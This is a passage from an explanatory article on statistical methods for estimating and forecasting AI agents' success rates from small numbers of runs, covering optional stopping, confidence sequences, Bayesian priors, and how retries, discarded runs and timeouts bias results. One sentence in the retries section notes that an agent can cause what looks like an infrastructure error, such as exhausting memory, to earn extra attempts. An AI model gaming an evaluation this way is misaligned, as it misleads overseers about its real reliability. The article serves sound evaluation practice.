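Each candidate rate has a score of 1 before the first run. After 5 successes in 7 runs, the score for a candidate rate of 20% is 29, meaning these results were 29 times as probable under the rival forecast as under a 20% success rate. The score for a candidate rate of 30% is 5.

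The true value of p is unlikely to get a high score. To see why, let a be the rival's probability that the next run succeeds, which works out at (S + 1)/(n + 2). A success multiplies the score by a/p, and a failure multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − p). If p is the true value, the average multiplier is

p · a/p + (1 − p) · (1 − a)/(1 − p) = a + (1 − a) = 1

So the score against the true p behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

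Ville's inequality then limits the gambler's chance of ever making a large gain. Someone who starts with 1 unit, plays fair games and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the gambler quits on reaching 20, the average holding is still at most 1 unit. That average is at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20, so the chance is at most 1 in 20.

The interval after each run therefore contains every value of p whose score is below 20. It excludes the true value only if that value's score reaches 20, which happens in at most 5% of campaigns, however long they last. For 5 successes in 7 runs, the condition is p⁵(1 − p)² > 1/3,360, which holds for p between 21.7% and 98.2%.

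*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) gets the same kind of interval by dividing the prior density of each value (its weight before the data) by its posterior density (its weight afterwards). With equal prior weights, that ratio equals the score above. The 95% guarantee doesn't require the prior to be correct, although a bad choice makes the intervals wider. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) describes a 1970 version by the statistician Herbert Robbins, in which the rival forecast uses an estimate updated after each observation. In the example the two versions coincide, because (S + 1)/(n + 2) is such an estimate.

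Suppose the two failures in the example came on the third and fifth runs. The intervals would then develop like this:

| Run | Successes so far | Confidence sequence | Ordinary exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 13% to 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 7% to 99.6% | 9% to 99.2% |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 14% to 99.7% | 19% to 99.4% |
| 5 | 3 of 5 | 10% to 97.0% | 15% to 94.7% |
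| 6 | 4 of 6 | 16% to 97.7% | 22% to 95.7% |
| 7 | 5 of 7 | 22% to 98.2% | 29% to 96.3% |

The intervals in a confidence sequence all contain the true rate at once with the stated confidence, so the team may also keep the tightest limits reached so far. Here that lowers the final upper limit from 98.2% to 97.0%, the limit at run five. If both failures had come first, the upper limit would have fallen to 87% after two runs and stayed there. The team should register this rule too, since it makes the interval depend on the order of the results.

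### What the freedom to stop costs

At seven runs, the confidence sequence is about 9 percentage points wider than the ordinary exact interval, so a team needs more runs to support the same claim. Raising the lower limit above 50% takes six straight successes with the ordinary two-sided interval and eight with the confidence sequence. Raising it above 90% takes 36 straight successes with the ordinary interval and 69 with the confidence sequence.

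The confidence sequence is wider than a short campaign needs. If p is 50%, it excludes p during the first 20 runs in only 1.5% of campaigns. The rest of the 5% error allowance is for campaigns that go on far longer. A team that knows it will stop by run 20 can get a narrower interval from a method designed for that limit.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that an interval is right when the team stops, whatever stopping rule it follows, if and only if it is right at every run. If an interval is right at every run, it is right at the last one. For the other direction, suppose a team stops as soon as the interval excludes p. If the interval keeps its stated error rate even under this rule, the chance that it ever excludes p is no higher than that rate. So the team can get a narrower interval only by giving up some freedom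 over when to stop, for example by committing to a cap or a target.

A confidence sequence keeps the interval valid under optional stopping, but the raw success rate is as biased as before. If an agent's true success rate is 50% and the team stops as soon as successes outnumber failures, half of the campaigns end after one run, with an interval from 2.5% to 100%. That interval contains the true rate, but the raw rates average 78.5% across all campaigns.

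The example team has a registered rule, so it should report the exact interval of 29% to 96%. The confidence sequence would be useful if the team had broken its rule or never had one, provided it counted every run and based its decision to stop only on results it had already seen. Both intervals also assume that runs are independent and p stays constant.

### Confidence sequences in AI evaluation

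Most of the recent work uses confidence sequences to save money on large evaluations. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) measures an agent's average winnings over independent hands of a game against fixed opponents. Like optstop, it stops when the interval is narrow enough, but it uses a confidence sequence, so its coverage holds despite the repeated checks. According to its title, the saving is a factor of 74.

*CELEUS* (2026) applies the idea to a language model and a fixed pool of test questions. It picks the questions likely to be most informative, uses predicted scores for the rest, and adjusts for the questions' unequal chances of being picked. It reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer scored questions than earlier methods. But *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* found that picking questions uniformly at random sometimes beat more adaptive strategies.

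These savings come from having many questions or hands to average over. A campaign that repeats one task is closer to Mouzouni's setting, in which a model answers the same question up to 20 times and sampling stops early if the most frequent answer is certain enough. Mouzouni's certified rule requires a gap between the shares of the two most frequent answers that is wide enough to rule out a mistake at any sample size. At an error rate of 5%, that rule can't stop before the 53rd sample, even if every answer is identical. It therefore never triggers within 20 samples, and Mouzouni concludes that certified stopping saves no samples at such budgets. The experiments used a less strict rule that can stop after nine samples but carries no guarantee.

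That conclusion is too pessimistic. Mouzouni's rule is slow because it uses a general bound for any number of possible answers and splits its error allowance over all sample sizes. A team could instead take the model's first answer and use the beta-binomial sequence to test whether later samples repeat it more than half the time. Eight repeats in a row raise the lower limit above 50%, which is enough because an answer that comes up more than half the time must be the most frequent one. This rule can also stop after nine samples, with a 95% guarantee. It won't help if no answer has a majority, but certified stopping can work within 20 samples on easy questions.

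*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) uses repeated sampling to decide whether a model's rate of invalid answers to a given question is acceptable. The verdict can be that the rate is below the limit, that it is above the limit, or that there isn't enough evidence to decide. The third verdict is especially useful for small campaigns. The example team's 5 of 7, for instance, would leave it undecided whether the agent succeeds more than half the time. The interval given by the paper's printed formula is slightly too narrow to hold over unlimited sampling when about half the answers are invalid, but the three verdicts work with any valid confidence sequence.

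### Comparing two robots

Robotics researchers, like agent teams, have few runs to work with, because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, report that 10 to 60 trials per setting are typical. They want to find out which of two policies (the programs that control a robot) succeeds more often, and to stop testing as soon as the answer is clear. In their simulations, repeating a standard test after every trial produced too many false positives.

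Their own test, STEP, requires a maximum number of trials in advance. Before the first trial, a computer works through the possible pairs of success counts for the two policies and decides which ones would justify stopping. It spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false positive evenly over the planned trials and, at each point, allows as many stops as the risk accumulated so far permits. Because the maximum is fixed, none of that risk has to be reserved for later trials that will never happen. STEP needed up to 40% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, and the reduction was largest when the two policies had similar success rates.

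In one experiment, an early version of a two-armed robot's policy folded a towel successfully in 56% of 50 trials, and a later version in 92% of 50. STEP would have stopped after 21 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum set beforehand, and two other sequential methods after 20. In another experiment, two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and none of the methods could determine which was better. Snyder and colleagues estimate that gaps of this size require a maximum of about 500 trials, roughly ten times the current norm. A team with seven runs of each of two agents can therefore hope to detect only very large differences.

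One way to get more out of each trial is to give partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare policies on scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their test, N-SCORE, is again a betting game. It starts with 1 unit and after each pair of trials multiplies the total by

1 + ξ · (new policy's score − old policy's score)

The stake ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the program sets it using only earlier trials. The test declares the new policy better if the total reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the game is fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

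Snyder and colleagues applied this to existing results for five simulated tasks and five tasks on real robots:

| Method | Simulated runs | Real-robot runs |
|---|---|---|
| All planned runs | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure only | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, success or failure only | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

When runs were scored only as success or failure, STEP needed fewer of them than N-SCORE. Snyder and colleagues explain that methods valid for any number of trials, such as N-SCORE, leave part of their error allowance unused, as the beta-binomial sequence does in short campaigns. Scoring runs with partial credit more than made up for N-SCORE's disadvantage.

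A team testing an agent could score subtasks in the same way, but a higher subtask score doesn't establish a higher p, because an agent may complete more subtasks than its rival and still finish the whole task no more often.

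## Bayesian reports and forecasts of the next runs

A Bayesian analysis of 5 successes in 7 runs gives the same result whether the team planned seven runs or stopped at its fifth success. If the team starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, the mean estimate of p is 67%, and p has a 95% probability of lying between 35% and 91%. The same analysis gives a 34% chance that the next three runs all succeed. However, the team has to choose a starting distribution for p, and the 95% probability holds only on average over that distribution.

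### One curve for both rules

The prior is a distribution that describes what the team believes about p before the campaign. The analysis multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results at each value of p, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The result is the posterior, the updated distribution for p.

For five successes and two failures, the likelihoods under the two rules are

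seven planned runs: 21 · p⁵ · (1 − p)²

stop at the fifth success: 15 · p⁵ · (1 − p)²

The 21 and the 15 count the possible orders of the results under each stopping rule. Neither number depends on p, so the two curves differ only in height, and rescaling removes that difference. The same prior therefore gives the same posterior under either rule.

With a uniform prior, which gives every value of p the same weight, the posterior after S successes and F failures in n runs is Beta(S + 1, F + 1), with mean (S + 1)/(n + 2). For 5 successes in 7 runs, the posterior is Beta(6, 3), with mean 6/9, or about 67%. It peaks at the raw rate of 71%, and 86% of its area lies above p = 50%.

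The posterior mean equals the unbiased estimate of 4/6 only by coincidence. If all five of five runs succeed, the posterior mean is 86% and the unbiased estimate is 100%. If the fifth success comes at run ten, the posterior mean is 50% and the unbiased estimate is 44%.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof that covers other stopping rules too. The results, in order, determine whether the rule ends the campaign there, so the probability of stopping given those results is 1 whatever p is, and multiplying by it leaves the likelihood unchanged. For 5 of 7, the posterior mean is 67% under all four rules, which gave unbiased estimates between 56% and 71%. For 8 of 10 under the extension rule, where the candidates were 60%, 80% and 100%, the posterior mean is 75%.

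The proof assumes that the reader has all the results. If a team runs three campaigns and publishes only the best, a likelihood that treats the published counts as the full data is wrong. The proof also assumes that the decision to stop gives no information about p beyond those results. This assumption fails if an engineer stops because the agent's logs show that its successes were flukes, since the counts don't include that information.

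Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in 1963 that researchers may properly collect data until they have proved or disproved their point, or "until the data collector runs out of time, money, or patience" (quoted in Hendriksen and colleagues).

### Three successes in twelve trials

A well-known example, relayed by Ferson (2014), shows how far this is from ordinary significance testing. A scientist called Adam makes 12 trials, gets 3 successes and leaves the lab. His colleague Bill tests whether the success probability is below one half. Bill assumes that Adam planned 12 trials and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true rate is 50%. Here that is the probability of three or fewer successes, which is 299/4,096, or 7.3%, above the usual 5% threshold.

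Another scientist, Charlotte, then points out that Adam may have kept going until his third success. In that case the extreme results are those that take 12 trials or more. Their probability is 134/4,096, or 3.3%, so the same data are now significant.

Ferson suggests that someone who doesn't know the stopping rule should report a range of at least 3.3% to 7.3%, and asks whether other rules would widen it. A colleague, Jack Siegrist, proposed that Adam might have stopped after two successes in a row, which would widen the range. If Adam's last two trials were his first such pair, the chance of needing 12 or more trials is 233/2,048, or 11.4%.

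The likelihood is proportional to p³(1 − p)⁹ in all three cases. So with a uniform prior, the posterior probability that p is at least 50% is 4.6%, whichever rule Adam followed.

In the agent campaign, the choice of stopping rule affects only tests of whether the agent is worse than some standard. For a test of whether 5 successes in 7 runs is too poor a result for an agent with a 90% success rate, the p-value is 15% if seven runs were planned and 11% under the target-count rule.

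Bayesians object that the p-value depends on results that never happened. Their critics answer that those results show how often a method would mislead people. The statistician Peter Armitage made this argument to Savage and others in a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (2021). He agreed that posteriors ignore the stopping rule but considered this a flaw, because an investigator might deliberately stop once the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) likewise objects that a researcher who keeps trying until the data look bad for a hypothesis hasn't tested it stringently.

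### Right on average over the prior

A simple example shows the problem Armitage raised. Suppose a team starts from a uniform prior, updates after every run, and stops as soon as the posterior probability that p exceeds 50% reaches 95%. If the first four runs succeed, the team stops there. If p is exactly 50%, the team has a 16.5% chance of stopping within 20 runs, compared with a 5.8% chance of reaching the threshold if it checks only once, after run 20. With no limit on runs, it is certain to stop eventually.

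Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, found the same thing in tests that compare two versions of a product. With a flat prior, stopping on the posterior probability "exactly reproduces naive peeking". They add that many commercial platforms work this way by default.

The posterior is still calibrated on average across many campaigns if the agents' success rates follow the prior. If many teams follow this rule with a limit of 20 runs, and their agents' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, as the uniform prior assumes, about 38% of the campaigns stop early. Only 3.5% of those have an agent with p below 50%. The posterior probability that p is above 50% averages 96.5% when these campaigns stop, which exactly matches the share of their agents with p above 50%.

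The guarantee fails if the prior describes the agents badly. Suppose instead that half the agents have p = 40% and half have p = 60%. Then 11% of the campaigns that stop are wrong about which side of 50% their agent is on. Most of these errors come from campaigns that stop at 4 of 4, of which 16% are wrong. If every team makes 20 runs and applies the same 95% threshold only at the end, 2.5% of the campaigns that meet it are wrong. Optional stopping makes a poor prior more harmful here because it ends campaigns before they have enough data to outweigh the prior.

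*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) warns about this mismatch in general and notes that analysts rarely know the true distribution of the quantity they are estimating. It recommends adjusting posterior intervals so that they have the stated coverage whatever the truth is.

Under the target-count rule, the uniform-prior interval's coverage averages exactly 95% over all values of p. Coverage is also about 95% at p = 50%, but it falls to 86% at p = 97%. Above 99.6% it is zero, because even the interval for 5 of 5 ends there. The exact interval has no such gap, so it is the better choice for a team that needs a guarantee for very reliable agents.

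### The dispute over Bayes factors

Psychologists and statisticians have argued about optional stopping mostly in connection with the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The score behind the confidence sequence is a Bayes factor. For 5 successes in 7 runs, comparing an unknown p, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a p of exactly 50% gives 128/168, or 0.76. The results slightly favour exactly 50%, although most of the uniform-prior posterior lies above it.

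A Bayes factor protects better against Armitage's investigator than the posterior probability in the stopping rule above. By Ville's inequality, the Bayes factor against the true value of p has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, Wagenmakers and Gronau (2019) say that a researcher who waits for evidence for a false alternative will probably "wait in vain".

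The protection depends on the threshold. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes a simulation by John Kruschke of 1,000 sequences of up to 1,500 tosses of a fair coin. When the Bayes factor determined when to stop, just over 20% of the sequences ended in a false rejection of fairness. Ville's inequality allows a rate this high at a low threshold, since the limit on false rejections is 33% for a Bayes factor of 3.

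The recent argument began when two groups of psychologists reported that stopping rules distort the distribution of Bayes factors. Jeffrey Rouder replied in 2014 that they were judging Bayesian statistics "as if they were frequentist statistics". He simulated 20,000 experiments under each of two hypotheses and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. When he grouped the experiments by their final odds, the odds still matched the ratio of experiments from the two hypotheses, despite optional stopping. Where the odds were 3 to 1, for example, about three times as many experiments came from the favoured hypothesis as from the other.

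Sanborn, Hills and colleagues (2014) conceded that calling such Bayes factors uninterpretable was an overstatement, but maintained that stopping rules still influence which data researchers collect. Hendriksen and colleagues later proved that Rouder's match holds for any stopping rule, provided the prior does not depend on the rule.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, looked at how Rouder had generated the data. When a hypothesis allowed many effect sizes, he drew a new true effect from the prior for each experiment. They fixed the effect instead. In their example, wheat grows to 1 metre on average with an old fertiliser and to 1.3 metres with a new one. With ten observations per experiment, the calculated odds were slightly off. When the simulation stopped at odds of 10 to 1, early stops overstated the evidence considerably.

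De Heide and Grünwald argue that this matters because few people believe their default priors. One common prior for a coin's bias makes a value within one percentage point of 0 or 100% ten times as likely as a value between 49% and 51%. Someone who believed this prior should accept a bet that pays 11 cents in the first case and costs a dollar in the second. When the two researchers offered this bet to several Bayesians who use the prior, most refused.

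Rouder defended his position again in a 2019 paper with Haaf, but the two sides agree about the mathematics. Rouder's side has shown that posterior odds are calibrated under any stopping rule if the prior fairly describes the possibilities. The odds can still be misleading at a particular true value, and De Heide and Grünwald have shown that optional stopping makes this worse. Which result matters more depends on whether the analyst would bet on the prior. Most small agent teams wouldn't, so De Heide and Grünwald's result seems more relevant to them. Hendriksen and colleagues sensibly treat Rouder's property as a good sanity check for exploratory work, but call for error guarantees as well when decisions involve money or health.

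### Choosing a prior

With seven runs, the prior can matter more than anything else in the analysis. A prior can be described by the number of imaginary successes and failures it adds to the real ones. The uniform prior adds one of each. A sceptic might add two successes and eight failures, and an optimist eight successes and two failures. The table gives the posterior means.

| Prior | After 5 of 7 | After 50 of 70 |
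|---|---|---|
| Uniform (adds 1 and 1) | 67% | 71% |
| Sceptical (adds 2 and 8) | 41% | 65% |
| Optimistic (adds 8 and 2) | 76% | 72% |

The sceptic and the optimist are 35 points apart after seven runs and 7.5 points apart after seventy.

The uniform prior also influences the result, because its two imaginary runs pull every estimate towards 50%. This table compares the posterior mean under that prior with the raw rate for campaigns that stop at the fifth success. Bias and root mean squared error are in percentage points.

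| True success probability p | Bias of the posterior mean | Error of the posterior mean | Error of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +5.8 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 50% | +3.3 | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| 70% | −2.2 | 11.9 | 16.8 |
| 90% | −9.8 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

For middling agents, the posterior mean is clearly more accurate than the raw rate. For an excellent agent, it is almost ten points too low on average, and a team that expects its agent to be excellent should disclose this.

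Some default priors bring the stopping rule back in. The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed building the prior from the amount of information the experiment should yield at each p. For runs that succeed or fail, his rule gives a weight proportional to

√(E[N] / (p(1 − p)))

If the team fixes the number of runs, E[N] is constant, so the prior adds half a success and half a failure. The posterior mean for 5 successes in 7 runs is then 5.5/8, or 68.8%. If the team instead stops at r successes, E[N] is r/p, so the prior gives small values of p extra weight, and the posterior mean is 5/7.5, or 66.7%.

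de Heide and Grünwald point out that the second prior is improper, which means that its total weight is infinite. Five successes are enough to produce a usable posterior anyway, and the gap of two points is trivial beside the width of the interval. But a team that uses Jeffreys' rule can't also claim that its analysis ignores the stopping rule.

A team with a long record can use empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from past results. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulations, a well-fitted empirical prior gave the lowest estimation error. They ask for at least 200 past experiments and warn that using only the winners will distort the prior. A prior built from published agent successes would be distorted in the same way.

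A small team could instead take its prior from a benchmark with repeated runs. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34% of tasks on a single try, and a prior that adds about 0.27 successes and 0.51 failures to the observed counts roughly reproduces its results over five tries. This prior puts most of its weight on success rates near 0 and 100%. It gives the next run a 68% chance of success after 5 successes in 7 runs and 91% after 5 in 5, compared with 67% and 86% from the uniform prior. Using it is reasonable only if the new task resembles those in the benchmark.

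### From the posterior to the next runs

The forecast for the next run is the posterior mean, 67%. For several runs, the calculation updates after each imagined success. If the next run succeeds, the record becomes 6 of 8 and the chance for the run after it rises to 7/10, then to 8/11. The probability that the next three all succeed is therefore

6/9 × 7/10 × 8/11 = 34%

For m successes in a row, the product simplifies to 336/((m + 6)(m + 7)(m + 8)). Many people would instead use the raw rate as p and raise it to the power m. The table compares the two methods.

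| Event | Uniform-prior forecast | Raw rate used as p |
|---|---|---|
| The next run succeeds | 67% | 71% |
| The next three all succeed | 34% | 36% |
| The next five all succeed | 20% | 19% |
| The next ten all succeed | 7% | 3% |
| At least one of the next three succeeds | 94% | 98% |
| At most two of the next seven succeed | 10% | 2% |

The forecast is lower than the raw rate for the next run, but twice as high as the multiplied raw rate for ten successes in a row. Multiplying the raw rate leaves out the chance that the agent is much better or worse than 71%. Suppose an agent's p is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. Its average is 70%, and 0.7¹⁰ is about 3%. But a 90% agent succeeds ten times in a row 35% of the time, so the chance averaged over both values of p is over 17%. The same uncertainty makes a very poor second campaign more likely, as the last row shows.

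Replacing the raw rate with the corrected estimate of 67% makes the long forecast worse, since 0.67 to the tenth power is under 2%. Correcting for the stopping rule does not account for uncertainty about p.

Forecasts of long series depend on the prior much more than forecasts for the next run or two. The chance of ten straight successes is 0.15% under the sceptic's prior above and 12% under the optimist's. A team that quotes such a figure after seven runs should state its prior and show the result under at least one alternative.

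### Scoring the forecast later

Anyone can check a forecast of the next seven runs by making those runs, even though nobody can observe the success rate p. Before making them, the team has to write down the event it is forecasting, the number of runs and the prior, and it then has to count every run.

A common measure for a single run is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 67% scores 0.11 if the run succeeds and 0.44 if it fails, while the raw rate of 71% scores 0.08 or 0.51. Over many runs with a true success rate of p, the average score is p(1 − p) plus the average squared gap between the forecast and p, so exaggerated forecasts raise the average.

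One campaign is too few to show which method is better. For agents with p = 70% whose campaigns stop at the fifth success, the average score for the next run is 0.224 with the uniform prior and 0.238 with the raw rate. With one forecast per campaign, that difference reaches twice its standard error after about 110 campaigns. A company that tests agents every week could collect this many and also check whether about two thirds of the runs it forecast at 67% succeeded.

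The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. After 5 successes in 5 runs, a forecast based on the raw rate treats success as certain, so a single failure brings an infinite penalty. With a uniform prior, the forecast probability of failure is one in seven, and the penalty for a failure is moderate.

This score also works for the number of successes in a batch. If the next seven runs again produce five successes, the raw-rate forecast scores better, because it gave that result a probability of 32%, while the uniform-prior forecast gave it 23%. If they produce two, the uniform-prior forecast scores better, because it gave that result 6.9% and the raw-rate forecast gave it 2.0%.

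### What has to stay the same

The forecast applies only to further runs of the same task under the same protocol, with the same model, set-up and success test. A posterior describes uncertainty about one fixed p, so it does not account for changes such as the provider replacing the model.

The new runs must also be independent of each other. If ten runs share a server that might go down, the chance that all ten fail is higher than the forecast probability.

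A change in the model may not be obvious from the results. For example, AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. Given the first result and a uniform prior, an unchanged model would have a 14% chance of six or more successes in its next ten attempts. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have attributed the improvement to luck, so a team has to check the version and settings directly before relying on an old forecast.

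## Retries, discarded runs and unfinished runs

The estimates so far take the list of runs as given. But a team also decides which runs count, and that decision can bias the success rate more than the stopping rule does. Suppose the team with 5 successes in 7 runs reads the logs of its two failures and finds a dropped connection in one and a slow server in the other. It reclassifies both as infrastructure faults and excludes them. It now reports 5 of 5, or 100%, with an exact interval of 48% to 100% instead of 29% to 96%.

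The team stopped at its fifth success, as registered, but in practice it also left out any failure it could explain, a rule it had not registered. It opened logs only when a run failed, so the five successes may also contain dropped connections that nobody noticed.

### Checking only the failures

Suppose a team discards a share d of its failures and never discards a success. Each run that it counts is then a success with probability

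p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If an agent succeeds half the time and a team discards a third of the failures, the success rate among the remaining runs is 60%. If the team stops at the fifth success, the raw rate averages 64.5%, compared with 54.9% if it keeps every run. The corrected estimate, (r − 1)/(N − 1), averages 60%, so it removes the 4.5 points that come from the stopping rule but not the 10 that come from the discards. The stopping bias shrinks as the target number of successes grows, but this team would still report about 60% after a thousand runs.

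Retrying failures has a similar effect. The table gives the rate that each habit would produce over a very large number of runs.

| Treatment of failures | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Discard a third | 60% | 78% | 93% |
| Discard half | 67% | 82% | 95% |
| Retry each one once and report the last result | 75% | 91% | 99% |

The last row is the chance of at least one success in two tries, which is a legitimate measure when labeled as such, but it isn't p.

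Some faults do spoil runs, so a team may have good reason to exclude those runs. Suppose 30 of every 100 runs have connection trouble, which lowers the agent's chance of success from 70% to 40%. On average, the 70 clean runs give 49 successes and the 30 troubled ones give 12. Counting all 100 runs gives 61%, the agent's success rate on this unreliable connection. Discarding all the troubled runs gives 49 of 70, or 70%, its rate on a good connection. Discarding only the troubled runs that failed gives 61 of 82, or 74%, which is higher than its rate on either connection.

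The remedy is to apply the fault test to every run without seeing the result. A program can do this by reading the provider's error codes before the scoring script starts. If the test removes a run that turns out to be a success, the team has to make another run to reach its target.

A blind test can still inflate the success rate if failed runs last longer, because longer runs are more likely to hit a fault. Suppose successful runs take one hour, failed runs take two, and each hour has a 10% chance of an outage. The test removes 10% of the successes and 19% of the failures, so an agent with p = 70% appears to succeed 72% of the time. A test that covers only faults before the agent's first action, like the one in the sample registration, avoids this problem.

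### Infrastructure errors

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows how to limit retries. Arjmandi planned 800 runs of coding agents, using six combinations of model and harness, and allowed at most two retries for a run, only if it ended in an infrastructure error. Any graded result was final. A separate program graded the patches (the agents' code changes) afterwards, so the retry rule did not depend on whether a patch passed. Account problems such as exhausted credit had spoiled 71 attempts, which Arjmandi relabelled as infrastructure errors and ran again.

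Eight planned runs never received a grade, seven of them with the model DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek's published success rate is 19.7%, but it falls to 17.5% if every planned run without a pass counts as a failure. How the study classified errors matters much more than those seven runs. Another 30 of DeepSeek's 80 runs ended in errors that the study attributed to the agent, and these went to the grader like any others. If the study had classified them as infrastructure errors, more than a third of DeepSeek's runs would have been eligible for a retry.

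The limit on retries matters because an agent can cause what looks like an infrastructure error, for instance by using up the machine's memory. A team that retries such runs until they pass gives the agent extra attempts. Scoring faults are easier to repair. When a full disk produced 85 grading errors, Arjmandi regraded 114 suspect results. Regrading a saved patch gives the agent no extra attempt, as long as the team also regrades any successes the fault could have affected.

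AISI faced a smaller version of the problem when it tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones". According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these models succeeded "in every completed run", whereas an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never managed it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth.

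"Every completed run" therefore leaves out one run. If that run counts as a failure, GPT-6 Astra's success rate drops from 100% to 92%, and the one-sided 95% lower bound on p drops from 76% to 66%. Either result clearly shows that the model can carry out the attack, but a reader who wants to know how reliably it succeeds needs to know how many runs were left out.

### Timeouts

Arjmandi's program stopped any agent still running after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at that moment. Of the 81 graded runs that hit this limit, 22 had a passing patch. A design document deposited before the study specified that a timeout would count as a failure, and the first version of the paper described timeouts that way. The archived results showed that the grader had not applied this rule.

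The choice affects one of the study's main comparisons. With Claude Opus 4.8, the general-purpose harness deepagents hit the limit in 32 of 160 runs, while Anthropic's own harness hit it once. Recalculating the success rates under three rules, as shares of the 160 planned runs, gives:

| Treatment of timeouts | Anthropic's harness | deepagents |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the patch as it stands | 48.8% | 50.0% |
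| Count as failures | 48.8% | 43.1% |
| Discard | 49.1% | 53.9% |

The deepagents harness is about one point ahead, six behind or five ahead. These gaps are all within the study's margin of error of roughly nine points, but a team choosing a harness from the averages alone could pick either.

The first rule suits a user who will accept whatever patch exists after 20 minutes, and the second suits a user who needs the agent to finish on its own. Discarding timeouts is hard to defend because they are not a random sample of runs. Only 34% of the deepagents timeouts had a passing patch, compared with 54% of its other runs.

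In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) checked whether their treatment of timeouts had affected their conclusions. They studied compaction, in which a harness replaces an agent's history with something shorter once the model can't take in any more text. They restarted one coding session 105 times from the same point. The agent kept to its earlier plan in 24 of 35 runs with their own compaction method, 12 of 35 with a rival called pi-vcc, and 13 of 35 with the harness's default.

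Nine runs reached the 90-minute limit, and the registered rule scored them on the code they had committed by then. Two of the nine counted as successes, both with the researchers' own method. Five others had committed nothing but seemed to be on course. Woolford and Suzuki acknowledge that this slightly favoured their method, so they rescored the runs in two other ways:

| Scoring of the capped runs | Own method | pi-vcc | Default |
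|---|---|---|---|
| As registered | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| The two capped successes count as failures | 22 | 12 | 13 |
| All seven count as successes | 25 | 14 | 15 |

Their method remained significantly better than both rivals each time, with p-values of at most 0.021.

A limit in minutes also allows less work on a slower computer. When one set-up in the same study ran about 1.84 times slower for the same work, Woolford and Suzuki raised its limit to 155 minutes. A small team that rents its model can't control the speed so easily and may prefer a limit in tokens.

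### Runs still open at the end

Teams that run agents in parallel often have unfinished runs when they reach their target. Suppose a team starts ten runs at once and stops at the fifth success. If successes take about an hour and failures about two, the campaign ends before any run has failed. An agent with p = 50% gets at least five successes in ten runs 62% of the time, and all of those campaigns would report 5 of 5. If the team did one run at a time, only 3% of campaigns would report 5 of 5.

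The simplest solution is to let all ten runs finish and report all ten. A team that wants to keep its target-count rule can number the runs as they start and wait until every earlier run has finished before counting a later one. The campaign then ends at the fifth success in starting order. Runs with higher numbers don't count, whatever their results.

In Arjmandi's study, a spending limit halted the main experiment after 454 runs had been graded. At that point, the success rates for the four strongest combinations were about 5 percentage points higher than their final rates, while DeepSeek's was 10.3%, compared with 19.7% at the end. The halt may have left out the slow runs, but Arjmandi points out that two snapshots can't establish the cause and treats only the final rates as citable.

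Counting unfinished work as unsuccessful is a stricter solution. In *Large language model agents for dispersion engineering of visible achromatic metalenses*, Khalilian, Khalilian and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to design microscopic pillars for flat lenses. In one search, the agent made 2,560 proposals. The researchers simulated 2,435 of them, and 1,977 passed every test. The success rate is 77% if the 125 unsimulated proposals count as unsuccessful and 81% if they are excluded. In an agent campaign, counting unfinished runs as unsuccessful may understate the agent's performance, but it prevents a team from raising the success rate by abandoning runs that are going badly.

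### Restarts after a fix

If the team changes the prompt, the tools or the time limit, it needs to start a new campaign from zero, because p may have changed. The old runs stay on the record as a campaign that ended early.

Dropping the runs from before a fix biases the success rate even if the fix does nothing. Suppose an agent's true success rate is p = 50%, and whenever one of the first two runs fails, the team makes an ineffective change to the prompt and starts again. Once the first two runs both succeed, the team continues until it has five successes in total and reports only that last campaign. The raw rate it reports averages 68%, compared with 55% without restarts, because every reported campaign starts with two successes.

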